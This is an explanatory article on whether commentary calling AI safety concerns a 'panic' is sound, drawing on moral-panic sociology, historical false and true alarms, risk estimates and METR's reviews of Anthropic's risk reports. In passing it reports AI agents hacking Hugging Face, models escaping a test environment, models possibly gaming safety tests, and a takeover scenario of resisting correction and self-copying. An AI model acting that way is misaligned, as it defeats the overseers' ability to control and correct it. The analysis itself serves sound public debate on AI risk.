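# Public commentary that dismisses AI safety concerns as panic, and whether audience size says anything about the soundness of an argument

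## AI safety concerns, the charge of panic and the people who make it

AI safety concerns are worries that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause severe harm by acting against their makers' intentions, escaping human control or being misused. Some of the people who build these systems share the worries, as do some academics and politicians. Others, many with large followings, call the worries a panic, meaning a fear far out of proportion to the danger. The dispute intensified in 2023, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives.

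### What the concerns are

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the feared disasters by who or what causes them. In some scenarios, people use AI to do the damage. The standard worry is weapons. In 2022, researchers showed that a system designed to find new medicines could just as easily propose thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents. In other scenarios, the AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests, and nobody can stop it.

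The argument that humans could lose control of AI has several steps. Engineers cannot specify exactly what they want from a system, just as King Midas could not when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then was unable to eat. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help it reach that goal, so a capable system has reason to do both. A system that can improve its own design might quickly surpass human abilities. By the time its makers noticed a problem, it could resist correction, and it might succeed. Critics dispute nearly every step. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system (one well beyond human ability) would be indifferent to human values.

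An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety concerns include existential risks and much less severe ones, such as an attack on a power grid. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that a single paragraph of the EU's AI Act covers a range of these risks, including easier access to biological and chemical weapons and models that copy themselves or deviate from what people intended.

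The two sides interpret the same public facts differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with two other pioneers of today's AI, has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". But that same month, after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a sealed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

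### Likely disaster and possible disaster

People in this debate tend to confuse the claim that disaster is likely with the claim that it is possible enough to guard against. The second claim is much easier to support, since guarding against a disaster doesn't require expecting it. Homeowners, for example, buy insurance even though they fully expect their houses to stay standing.

The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is probably the best-known statement of the bolder claim. Many widely reported estimates are lower. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel prize, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe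 at 10 to 20 percent. Figures in that range make survival much more likely than not, but they are still far higher than the risk anyone would accept when boarding an airplane.

Andrew Ng, who helped to start the research group Google Brain, told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance was about one in 10 million over a century. That is a million times lower than Hubinger's minimum, and it covers ten times as many years. Ng therefore rejects both the modest claim and the bold one. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will bring the end of the world. But the zero applies only to 2030, and in the same interview Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate.

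Rebutting one claim about AI risk can leave others unanswered. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells a worried television host that nobody needs to fear extinction by 2030. A reader can accept that forecast and still think that a small chance of extinction by 2060 deserves a serious research budget. Marcus might not object, since he writes in the same piece that AI poses "many real risks".

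Whether a small risk justifies a precaution depends on how much we would have to give up to take it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), which opposes the skeptics, likens waiting for certainty to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. The comparison works for precautions that require little sacrifice. Halting AI development would require a lot, so someone could favor more safety research and oppose a halt with the same estimate of the risk. The survey also distinguishes AI risk denial, which dismisses the danger altogether, from AI risk skepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. By these definitions, many of the people who describe safety concerns as panic are skeptics.

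### The charge of panic

To call a fear a panic is to say that people are more frightened than the danger warrants. Sociologists call public alarm of this sort a moral panic, and writers on technology call it a technopanic when a new invention sets it off. The charge that AI safety concerns are a panic comes in five common forms.

- The fear repeats earlier scares: Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* calls it "the climate template, reproduced almost line for line".
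- It comes from science fiction, which is how Ng described it to Bloomberg TV in September 2026.
- It belongs to a cult, a word that a columnist at UnHerd used of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much AI safety research.
- It is marketing, or "AI panic marketing" in the phrase of Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, where the first exhibit is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
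- It distracts from harms that AI does already, as Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains.

Commentators freely combine these arguments. The UnHerd columnist used science fiction, the cult and the distraction within a few sentences. Some of the arguments are hard to reconcile. Ng thinks the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation, whereas LeCun, who is just as dismissive of the danger, told Forlini that chief executives who talk of extinction are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

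Several of the people who make the charge of panic also say that AI poses real dangers. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* grants that algorithmic systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics of AI argue in a levelheaded way, but objects to the use of fear to push governments into extreme measures. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, accuses the big AI companies of using the scare to build a cartel, but takes other dangers seriously, beginning with totalitarian control of information. The communication scholar Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that the risks can still be real.

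"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe. TechTarget reports that effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, often use it to dismiss people worried about the risks, and that the word partly serves to identify the speaker as a member of the group.

### Who makes the charge

Here, "commentator" means anyone who argues about AI risk before a general audience, whatever their training, including Huang, Hinton and Coxon. Those who dismiss AI safety concerns as panic fall into four rough groups.

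The most prominent people who make the charge are investors and executives. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Huang has called fears of an existential threat a "distraction". He has also suggested that the executives who voice them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Nvidia sells the chips that much of the industry runs on. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a widely read essay against AI fears in 2023. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, argued when he was Meta's president of global affairs that AI's current problems deserve full attention and that much of the rest is speculation.

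Journalists and podcasters are another group, and they range from scornful to half-persuaded. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation of September 2026 absurd. This group overlaps with the investors, because some investors have become broadcasters. The hosts of the podcast *All-In* made their names in technology investing, and Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, links the show to the US president's push for faster AI development.

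Scholars from other fields have training relevant to part of the question. Serazio, who chairs a communication department, studied more than seventy television commercials for AI. That is good preparation for judging whether a warning works as a sales pitch, but not whether an AI system could evade its operators. Ball approvingly quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

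The last group consists of AI researchers, so the dispute does not simply divide people who know AI from people who don't. LeCun and Ng helped to build the field. Timnit Gebru regards talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a prize with LeCun in 2018, are deeply worried.

Domain expertise here means knowledge gained by working on the behavior and risks of advanced AI, which is different from success in technology or business. Huang knows a great deal about chips and Andreessen about software companies, but neither kind of knowledge includes much practice in testing whether a model will deceive its overseers. Some of those who make the charge of panic lack domain expertise, while others have a fair amount. It varies even among AI researchers, since a person can spend decades making systems more capable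 and very little time studying how they go wrong.

A commentator without domain expertise may still be right, because the truth of the facts an argument rests on doesn't depend on who states them. Different forms of the charge also call for different kinds of knowledge. A historian, for example, can say more than an engineer about whether the fear repeats an earlier one. Ball goes much further, holding that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable as commentators. If so, this applies to LeCun, who spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist and now has a new AI company, as well as to Hubinger.

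### What the counters record

Reach is the number of people shown a piece of commentary, and it is usually measured by views, downloads and follower counts. Engagement metrics are the counts of views, likes, shares, comments and followers that a platform displays next to a post or video. Each count measures something narrower than most readers assume.

A view on X, formerly Twitter, requires very little. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views a post counts, including its author, wherever they see it. According to the company's developer guide, the number of times a post appears on screens is "not unique", so one user who sees it twice adds two. Ten people who each scroll past a post three times would therefore add thirty. Advertisers can also buy appearances, which X's system can report separately.

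YouTube's standard for counting a view is similarly low. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live* reports that a view now counts as soon as a video begins to play. This includes videos that start by themselves when someone rests a cursor on a thumbnail. YouTube counts "engaged views" separately, after some further seconds of playback. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* describes checks meant to ensure that views and likes come from people and not from computer programs.

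Someone who likes a post may agree with the argument, enjoy the joke or want to encourage a friend, and may not have read to the end. A share means that someone passed the post on. X counts plain reposts separately from quote posts, in which the user adds a comment, often an insult. A follower count is the number of accounts that have signed up to see whatever a person publishes next. Followers accumulate over years and for many reasons, so an investor with a million followers may have gained most of them through advice about startups.

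None of these numbers measures agreement, and the view count is the furthest from doing so. Constantin reports that Coxon's resignation post reached 150 million views, but a logged-in reader who opened it to mock it added as much to that total as one who was frightened by it.

### Sound arguments and three questions

A sound argument has true premises that support its conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the complaint that talk of existential risk is a distraction as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk has certain effects, including more hype and investment and a policy debate dominated by technology executives. The second is that if it has these effects, it draws attention away from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows, so the argument is sound if both premises are true. The researchers found that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold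 from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 petition for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the funding data and the reasoning carefully.

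An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If a chief executive's argument for AI risk is unsound, the risk may still exist, and a bad argument for calm does not prove that anyone should be alarmed.

Audience size is not part of the definition of soundness. It could still be a useful clue, as a full restaurant is a clue to the cooking, and so could a speaker's training or source of income. These possibilities raise three questions, which apply equally to the people who raise the alarm about AI. They have also drawn enormous audiences, and some of them work for companies that hope to sell shares to the public.

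1. Is a large audience a sign that an argument is sound?
2. Does expertise change people's views of the risk, and if so, in which direction?
3. What does a commentator's financial or professional interest show about the argument that he or she makes?

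## What calling a concern a moral panic commits one to

Anyone who calls a fear a panic is making a claim about the danger as well as the frightened people, because a fear can only be excessive relative to the danger. Sociologists have worked on that comparison for half a century. It is much harder to make for future hazards than for past damage such as broken windows.

### Where the idea comes from

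At Easter 1964, bored young people in Clacton, an English seaside resort, fought, smashed windows and wrecked a few beach huts, and a national newspaper reported a day of terror. The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the reaction in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Newspapers exaggerated the damage and predicted more of it. The police and the courts were harsher at later holidays, and Parliament increased the penalties for vandalism. The publicity also drew bigger crowds to the beaches, so the reaction helped produce more of the same behavior.

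In Cohen's account, a moral panic begins when a condition, event or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand, and experts offer diagnoses and cures. The trouble then fades or gets worse. Cohen calls the people who get the blame "folk devils", and in his study they were two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers. He never denied that windows were broken, and in an introduction to the 2002 edition he explained that calling something a moral panic means saying that people have exaggerated its extent or significance.

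Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in *Moral Panics* (1994):

- Concern: people worry more than before about some group or activity, and polls, news coverage or new bills show it.
- Hostility: they blame an identifiable group and treat it as an enemy.
- Consensus: a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportionality: the fear exceeds the real danger.
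- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and usually dies down again.

AI safety concerns meet some of these criteria better than others. Concern surged in 2023 and again in September 2026, which looks like volatility, but Swoboda and colleagues trace the fear of a machine that rapidly improves itself to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. Consensus is doubtful while researchers as eminent as LeCun and Ng disagree in public. Many people are hostile to AI companies, but the companies' chief executives differ from Cohen's folk devils, who were teenagers with little chance to answer back.

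Disproportionality matters most, because a justified alarm can meet the other four criteria. In March 2020, fear of a new coronavirus was intense, sudden and widely shared, and some people directed it at a scapegoat. The fear was not a moral panic, because the virus went on to kill millions.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested several signs of disproportionality. Campaigners may exaggerate or invent figures, the public may ignore other things that do as much harm, or fear may rise while the danger stays the same. These signs work well for a drug scare, where an investigator can look up the number of deaths. With advanced AI, nobody can say which figures are exaggerated without knowing roughly what the right figure is. Fear has risen since 2023, but the systems people fear have also become more capable.

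Other sociologists have noticed this difficulty. P. A. J. Waddington complained in 1986 that scholars who had called the British fear of mugging a moral panic had no test for how much fear was warranted. Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the concept fits nuclear, chemical and environmental hazards poorly because experts dispute how large those hazards are. Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001) examines the opposite error, describing how people manage not to react to atrocities and suffering they know about. Deciding whether a society is overreacting or underreacting therefore requires evidence about the danger.

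### Technopanics

The communication scholar Alice Marwick used the word "technopanic" in 2008 for the alarm over teenagers on MySpace, an early social network. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, developed the idea in a 2013 law review article. He listed reasons such alarms recur: older people distrust the habits of the young, bad news sells, interest groups gain from fear, and people assume that others are more easily corrupted than they are themselves. He paired the term with "threat inflation", which means exaggerating dangers to win support for a policy.

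*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a 2024 primer that Thierer wrote with Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley, applies the idea to AI. It borrows Thierer's definition of a technopanic as an intense response by the public, politicians or academics to "the emergence or use of media or technologies". This definition doesn't require the response to be excessive, so a fully justified alarm would qualify. The authors clearly have exaggerated alarms in mind, but their definition doesn't distinguish them from justified ones.

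They instead list signs that a piece of writing may belong to the technopanic: it uses quasi-religious language about godlike powers or the end times, draws on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and goes on to sympathize with violent resistance, calls for sweeping controls such as surveillance of research, or ignores the costs of what it recommends. Ignoring costs is a real fault in an argument, but the other signs concern style and remedies and reveal little about how dangerous the technology is.

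The psychologist Amy Orben gives a different account in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She begins with a pediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the movies. Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular and parents worry about it. Politicians hand the question to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, with little theory carried over from the last technology. Before they can settle anything, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

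Orben's cycle of technology panics does not show that worries about technology are empty, although people who dismiss AI fears sometimes treat it as proof. She argues that research moves too slowly and builds too little on earlier work to settle whether such worries are justified. Her cycle ends when researchers abandon the question, so it gives no reason to count the fears about radio, television and social media as investigated and refuted. She also wrote about the effects of media on young people, where the feared harm is usually gradual and hard to separate from everything else in a child's life.

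### The best case for the label

Many old fears of technology look foolish now. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects newspaper clippings about past inventions, has reprinted warnings about novels, bicycles, telephones and recorded music. The collection is funny, but it is also the start of a serious argument. Marc Andreessen relied on it when he called AI fears a moral panic in 2023.

If alarm greets almost every new technology, harmless or not, then alarm is weak evidence of danger. By Bayes' rule, hearing an alarm should multiply the odds of danger by the ratio of the chance of alarm if the technology is dangerous to the chance of alarm if it is harmless. If people raise the alarm about 95 percent of dangerous technologies and 90 percent of harmless ones, the odds rise by only about 6 percent. Thierer's reasons explain why the two chances might be so close, since nostalgia is pleasant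 and bad news is profitable whether or not the technology is dangerous. The primer quotes two analysts who describe news coverage of tech panics as "a game of one-upmanship".

Alarm can also produce bad law. In the early 1950s, the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books were turning children into delinquents. The US Senate held hearings in 1954, and publishers adopted a code that forbade vampires and werewolves. The code remained in place for more than half a century. Britain passed a law against horror comics in 1955. In 2012, Carol Tilley, a scholar of library science, reported after going through Wertham's papers that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

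The primer warns that the same sequence could happen with AI and do much more harm. It argues that extreme language encourages politicians to adopt rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation", and it cites some very extreme proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI. If such a law prevents a new medicine, the patients who would have taken it never learn what they lost, so they cannot complain.

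All this supports caution about alarms, especially about laws people propose when frightened, but it doesn't show that any particular alarm is false. If hearing an alarm barely raises the odds of danger, it doesn't lower them either. When a car alarm goes off every night, the owner can't tell from the sound whether there is a thief, and still has to check.

### Measuring the danger

The label "moral panic" cannot settle whether Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce an AI treaty with airstrikes is reasonable, because that depends on how likely the danger is. If he is right that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone, the proposal could be a reasonable precaution, but if the chance is one in 10 million, it is monstrous.

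Ng told the Senate forum that the chance of AI killing everyone is one in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to an average of 800 deaths. Hinton's range for the chance of catastrophe starts at 10 percent, which would amount to an average of 800 million deaths if the catastrophe were extinction. A safety rule that removed a tenth of the risk would save an average of 80 lives by Ng's figure and 80 million by the 10 percent figure. Anyone who calls the rule a product of panic has already assumed a risk close to Ng's figure, and needs a reason for that assumption besides the claim that people are panicking.

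The nearest thing to an independent estimate of the risk from today's leading models comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their makers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to the company's safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

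Someone who said in the autumn of 2026 that it was excessive to fear a catastrophe from Anthropic's existing models could fairly cite METR. But the same finding offers little comfort about later models, because existing models posed little danger only because their capabilities were limited, and AI companies are working to increase those capabilities.

Estimates of AI risk can go out of date quickly, so the same level of fear could be excessive in 2025 and reasonable in 2027. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was low, partly because the models were not capable enough. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The commentary adds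 that the company was less sure than before about the risk from models that automate research, since its best tests had become too easy to be informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

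These estimates are also only partly independent of Anthropic. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their effort "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a reader who distrusts Anthropic's account of its models will find little independent evidence in METR's review.

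In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why better estimates are scarce. She helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face for METR, and she describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "to put it generously, nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or merely better at passing the tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the investigators.

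There are no good measurements of the chance of extinction, which is a problem both for people who put it at 95 percent and for people who put it near zero. With this much uncertainty, it is fair to say that the danger is unproven, but calling the fear out of proportion goes beyond the evidence.

### What an archive of failed fears leaves out

Without direct measurements, critics of AI safety often argue from history that people feared earlier technologies, those fears came to nothing, and fears about AI will too. This argument is weak because a collection of foolish warnings leaves out the warnings that proved right, so it cannot show how often warnings are right. An archive of 100 failed fears would look the same whether its compilers left out 5 fears that came true, in which case about 5 percent of all the alarms were right, or 100, in which case half were.

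Leaded gasoline is one of the omissions. In 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Gasoline containing it went on sale in 1923. The following year, five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to the compound at a New Jersey refinery. Newspapers called it "loony gas" because the victims hallucinated. Midgley held a press conference where he washed his hands in the compound and breathed its vapor to show that it was safe.

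Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, worried about a slower harm. He warned in 1925 that lead from car exhausts would build up in city streets so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. He also called it perhaps the greatest public health question Americans had ever faced. A government committee studied about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades, the industry paid for most of that research. The United States began to phase out leaded gasoline in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from gasoline had lowered the IQs of Americans then living by a combined 824 million points, or between two and three points per person.

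Henderson's warning would have been rated poorly if judged by its tone. It was sweeping and speculative, concerned a harm that had not yet appeared, and called for drastic interference with a useful product. A committee's report supported the people who ridiculed it. Yet the outcry of the 1920s was right, even though it met the primer's definition of a technopanic.

Around 1930, Midgley introduced his other famous invention, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. He demonstrated their safety by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Almost nobody worried about CFCs for more than forty years. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer,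 reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". British scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict CFCs.

Because governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the worst damage to the ozone layer never happened. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and colleagues simulated a world without the restrictions and found that two-thirds of the layer would have disappeared by 2065. A schoolchild today could conclude that the ozone scare was one more fear that came to nothing. Successful precautions tend to look unnecessary afterward, which adds to the number of apparent false alarms.

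Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013, reviewed 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a health or environmental risk that wasn't real. They judged only four to be clear false alarms, including the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu. Many of the others were real risks or remained unsettled, and some had never led to regulation. Four is probably a low count, because the agency favors precaution and Hansen and Tickner had a strict standard for a false alarm. Their list also cannot show what share of all warnings prove right, since it consists of disputed cases. But it does suggest that critics have been too quick to dismiss warnings as false alarms.

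### Base rates still count

Still, every prediction so far that a technology will end civilization has been wrong, and anyone who makes a new one should explain what is different. A sensible person starts from the base rate, meaning the share of comparable warnings that came true, before looking at the details of the new case.

Suppose that 5 percent of widely feared technologies do the grave damage that people predict, so the starting odds for AI are 1 to 19. Suppose also that some piece of evidence about AI, such as a model evading its operators in a test, is four times as likely if the technology is gravely dangerous as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent. The danger remains unlikely because the base rate is low, but 17 percent is far too high to dismiss, and one moderately strong piece of evidence was enough to reach it. Both the 5 percent and the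 factor of four are invented, and the real dispute is over what those numbers should be.

How often past warnings proved right depends on which ones count as comparable. Fears about novels, radio and comics have a poor record, whereas fears about industrial poisons have a much better one. The concern that a chatbot might corrupt the young resembles the fears about comics, but concerns about systems that might help someone make a nerve agent, or that break into other companies' computers, are more like the fears about industrial poisons. AI safety concerns include both kinds, so judging them all by a single track record for "technology" will lead people to dismiss some too readily or take others too seriously.

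The unbroken record of failed extinction predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be left to record one that came true. It is still some evidence, since most of those predictions also implied smaller disasters along the way, which survivors would have noticed, and those disasters mostly did not happen.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also commonly argue, without disputing the size of the danger, that attention, money and legislative time are limited, so a committee session on hypothetical superintelligence takes time from biased hiring software or fake pornography. AI companies may even prefer that focus, because rules about future machines cost them less than rules about current products. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which added that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for AI.

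It is an open question whether AI safety concerns draw attention away from other problems. If they do, that is a good reason to change the subject, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. Similarly, if a heart charity drew donations away from cancer research, that would not show that heart disease is harmless.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others about its benefits. Then they asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

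Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but they stayed just as worried about present harms. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones.

The experiments are large and bear directly on the claim that frightened readers forget about everyday problems. They bear less on the claim about institutions, because a person answering a survey can be very worried about two things at once, while a legislature has limited time. Reading a few headlines also differs from living through months of heavy coverage. Critics who say that concern about extinction has crowded other harms off the political agenda need evidence about bills, budgets and newspaper space.

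Swoboda and colleagues examined the boom in investment and three other supposed effects of talk about existential risk. They asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it and whether it distracts anyone. They grant that technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that executives in other industries have long been prominent too, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down their risks. They also found little sign that AI companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline.

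Their strongest evidence concerns politicians. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. That is the reverse of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. One governor in one year is a small sample, and the researchers concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might help with present harms but do nothing about existential ones. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which seems right on the evidence up to 2024. It would take a new count to say the same of the political agenda since September 2026.

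### Human frailty and the off switch

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two more arguments popular in the media. Both are better than much of the commentary that appears alongside them because neither depends on calling anyone hysterical.

The premise of the argument from human frailty is that AI could threaten humanity's existence only through some human failing, such as carelessness, greed or poor regulation. If so, we can reduce the threat by correcting those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway because they also cause ordinary harm. The conclusion is that we need not spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over. LeCun's remark that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were in badly designed test environments fits this pattern.

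Swoboda and colleagues object most strongly to the final step. Learning which human failings matter most may require studying the takeover scenarios. Engineers who want to build a test environment without leaks, for instance, need to know what a capable agent will try when it finds a leak. They also doubt that every danger requires a failing. Several teams might each act responsibly, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. A defender can count not foreseeing the combination as a failing, but then every technological accident is due to human frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

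They add that we may be unable to correct our failings well enough, or in time. Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one camp of leading experts must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt our ability to judge the risk. The part of the argument that holds up is its sensible advice that much of the work of preventing an AI disaster is ordinary good engineering and regulation. It gives no reason to stop studying the extreme cases.

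According to the checkpoints argument, humanity would have many chances to stop before AI could destroy it. People would have to build a superintelligent system, give up control of its electricity and chips, either automate the whole economy or give the system access to terrible weapons, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was warning of an existential risk, mainly from misuse.

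Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence would probably fail. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, copy itself to other machines and make shutting it down very damaging. These abilities follow almost directly from their definition of superintelligence, so the argument will not persuade a critic who expects gradual progress, in which people would face weaker systems first and could learn from them. The main disagreement is over how suddenly such abilities would arrive.

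The researchers put more hope in stopping before anyone builds such a system. That would require developers to recognize that they are about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to. Models have shown abilities their makers did not expect. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

That record has since improved a little. Cotra notes that after the misalignment incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had slowed down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, to improve safety. The incidents served as something like a checkpoint, but each company slowed down voluntarily, and Cotra thinks that lasting safety will probably require common standards and enforcement.

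They did so because people had investigated the incidents and taken them seriously. Schmidt's question assumes that somebody will watch for trouble and that others will listen, so anyone who relies on the checkpoints argument has a reason not to dismiss those watching as a panicking crowd.

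## When a large audience is evidence that an argument is sound

The popularity of a belief can be evidence that it is true, even though many popular beliefs have been false. For that reason, textbooks on reasoning usually list it as a fallacy to argue that a claim is true because many people believe it (an appeal to popularity). If everyone in a lakeside town believes that the local fish are contaminated, however, a visitor should avoid the fish, because the whole town would probably not believe this if the fish were safe.

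Dedrick (2019), in *Is an Appeal to Popularity a Fallacy of Popularity?*, uses the lake example from a well-known textbook to argue that teachers should stop calling appeals to popularity a fallacy. When such an appeal fails, the reason is usually more specific. For example, the believers may have had no way of knowing, or they may all have relied on the same person. Dedrick's defense rests on an eighteenth-century theorem about when a majority is likely to be right.

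### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem has two conditions:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the chance that another is right.
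- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.

If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and the majority of a huge group is almost certain to be right.

Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right in 21.6 percent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 percent, so the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. With 101 judges, the figure rises to about 98 percent, because on average about 61 of them vote correctly and the number rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

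If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, then by the same arithmetic the majority of a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to doubt that people stay wrong more often than right for long. Anyone who noticed this pattern in their own judgments could reverse every one. But people can notice it only if they find out the right answers. A weather forecaster finds out every day, whereas someone who predicts whether AI will cause human extinction may wait decades.

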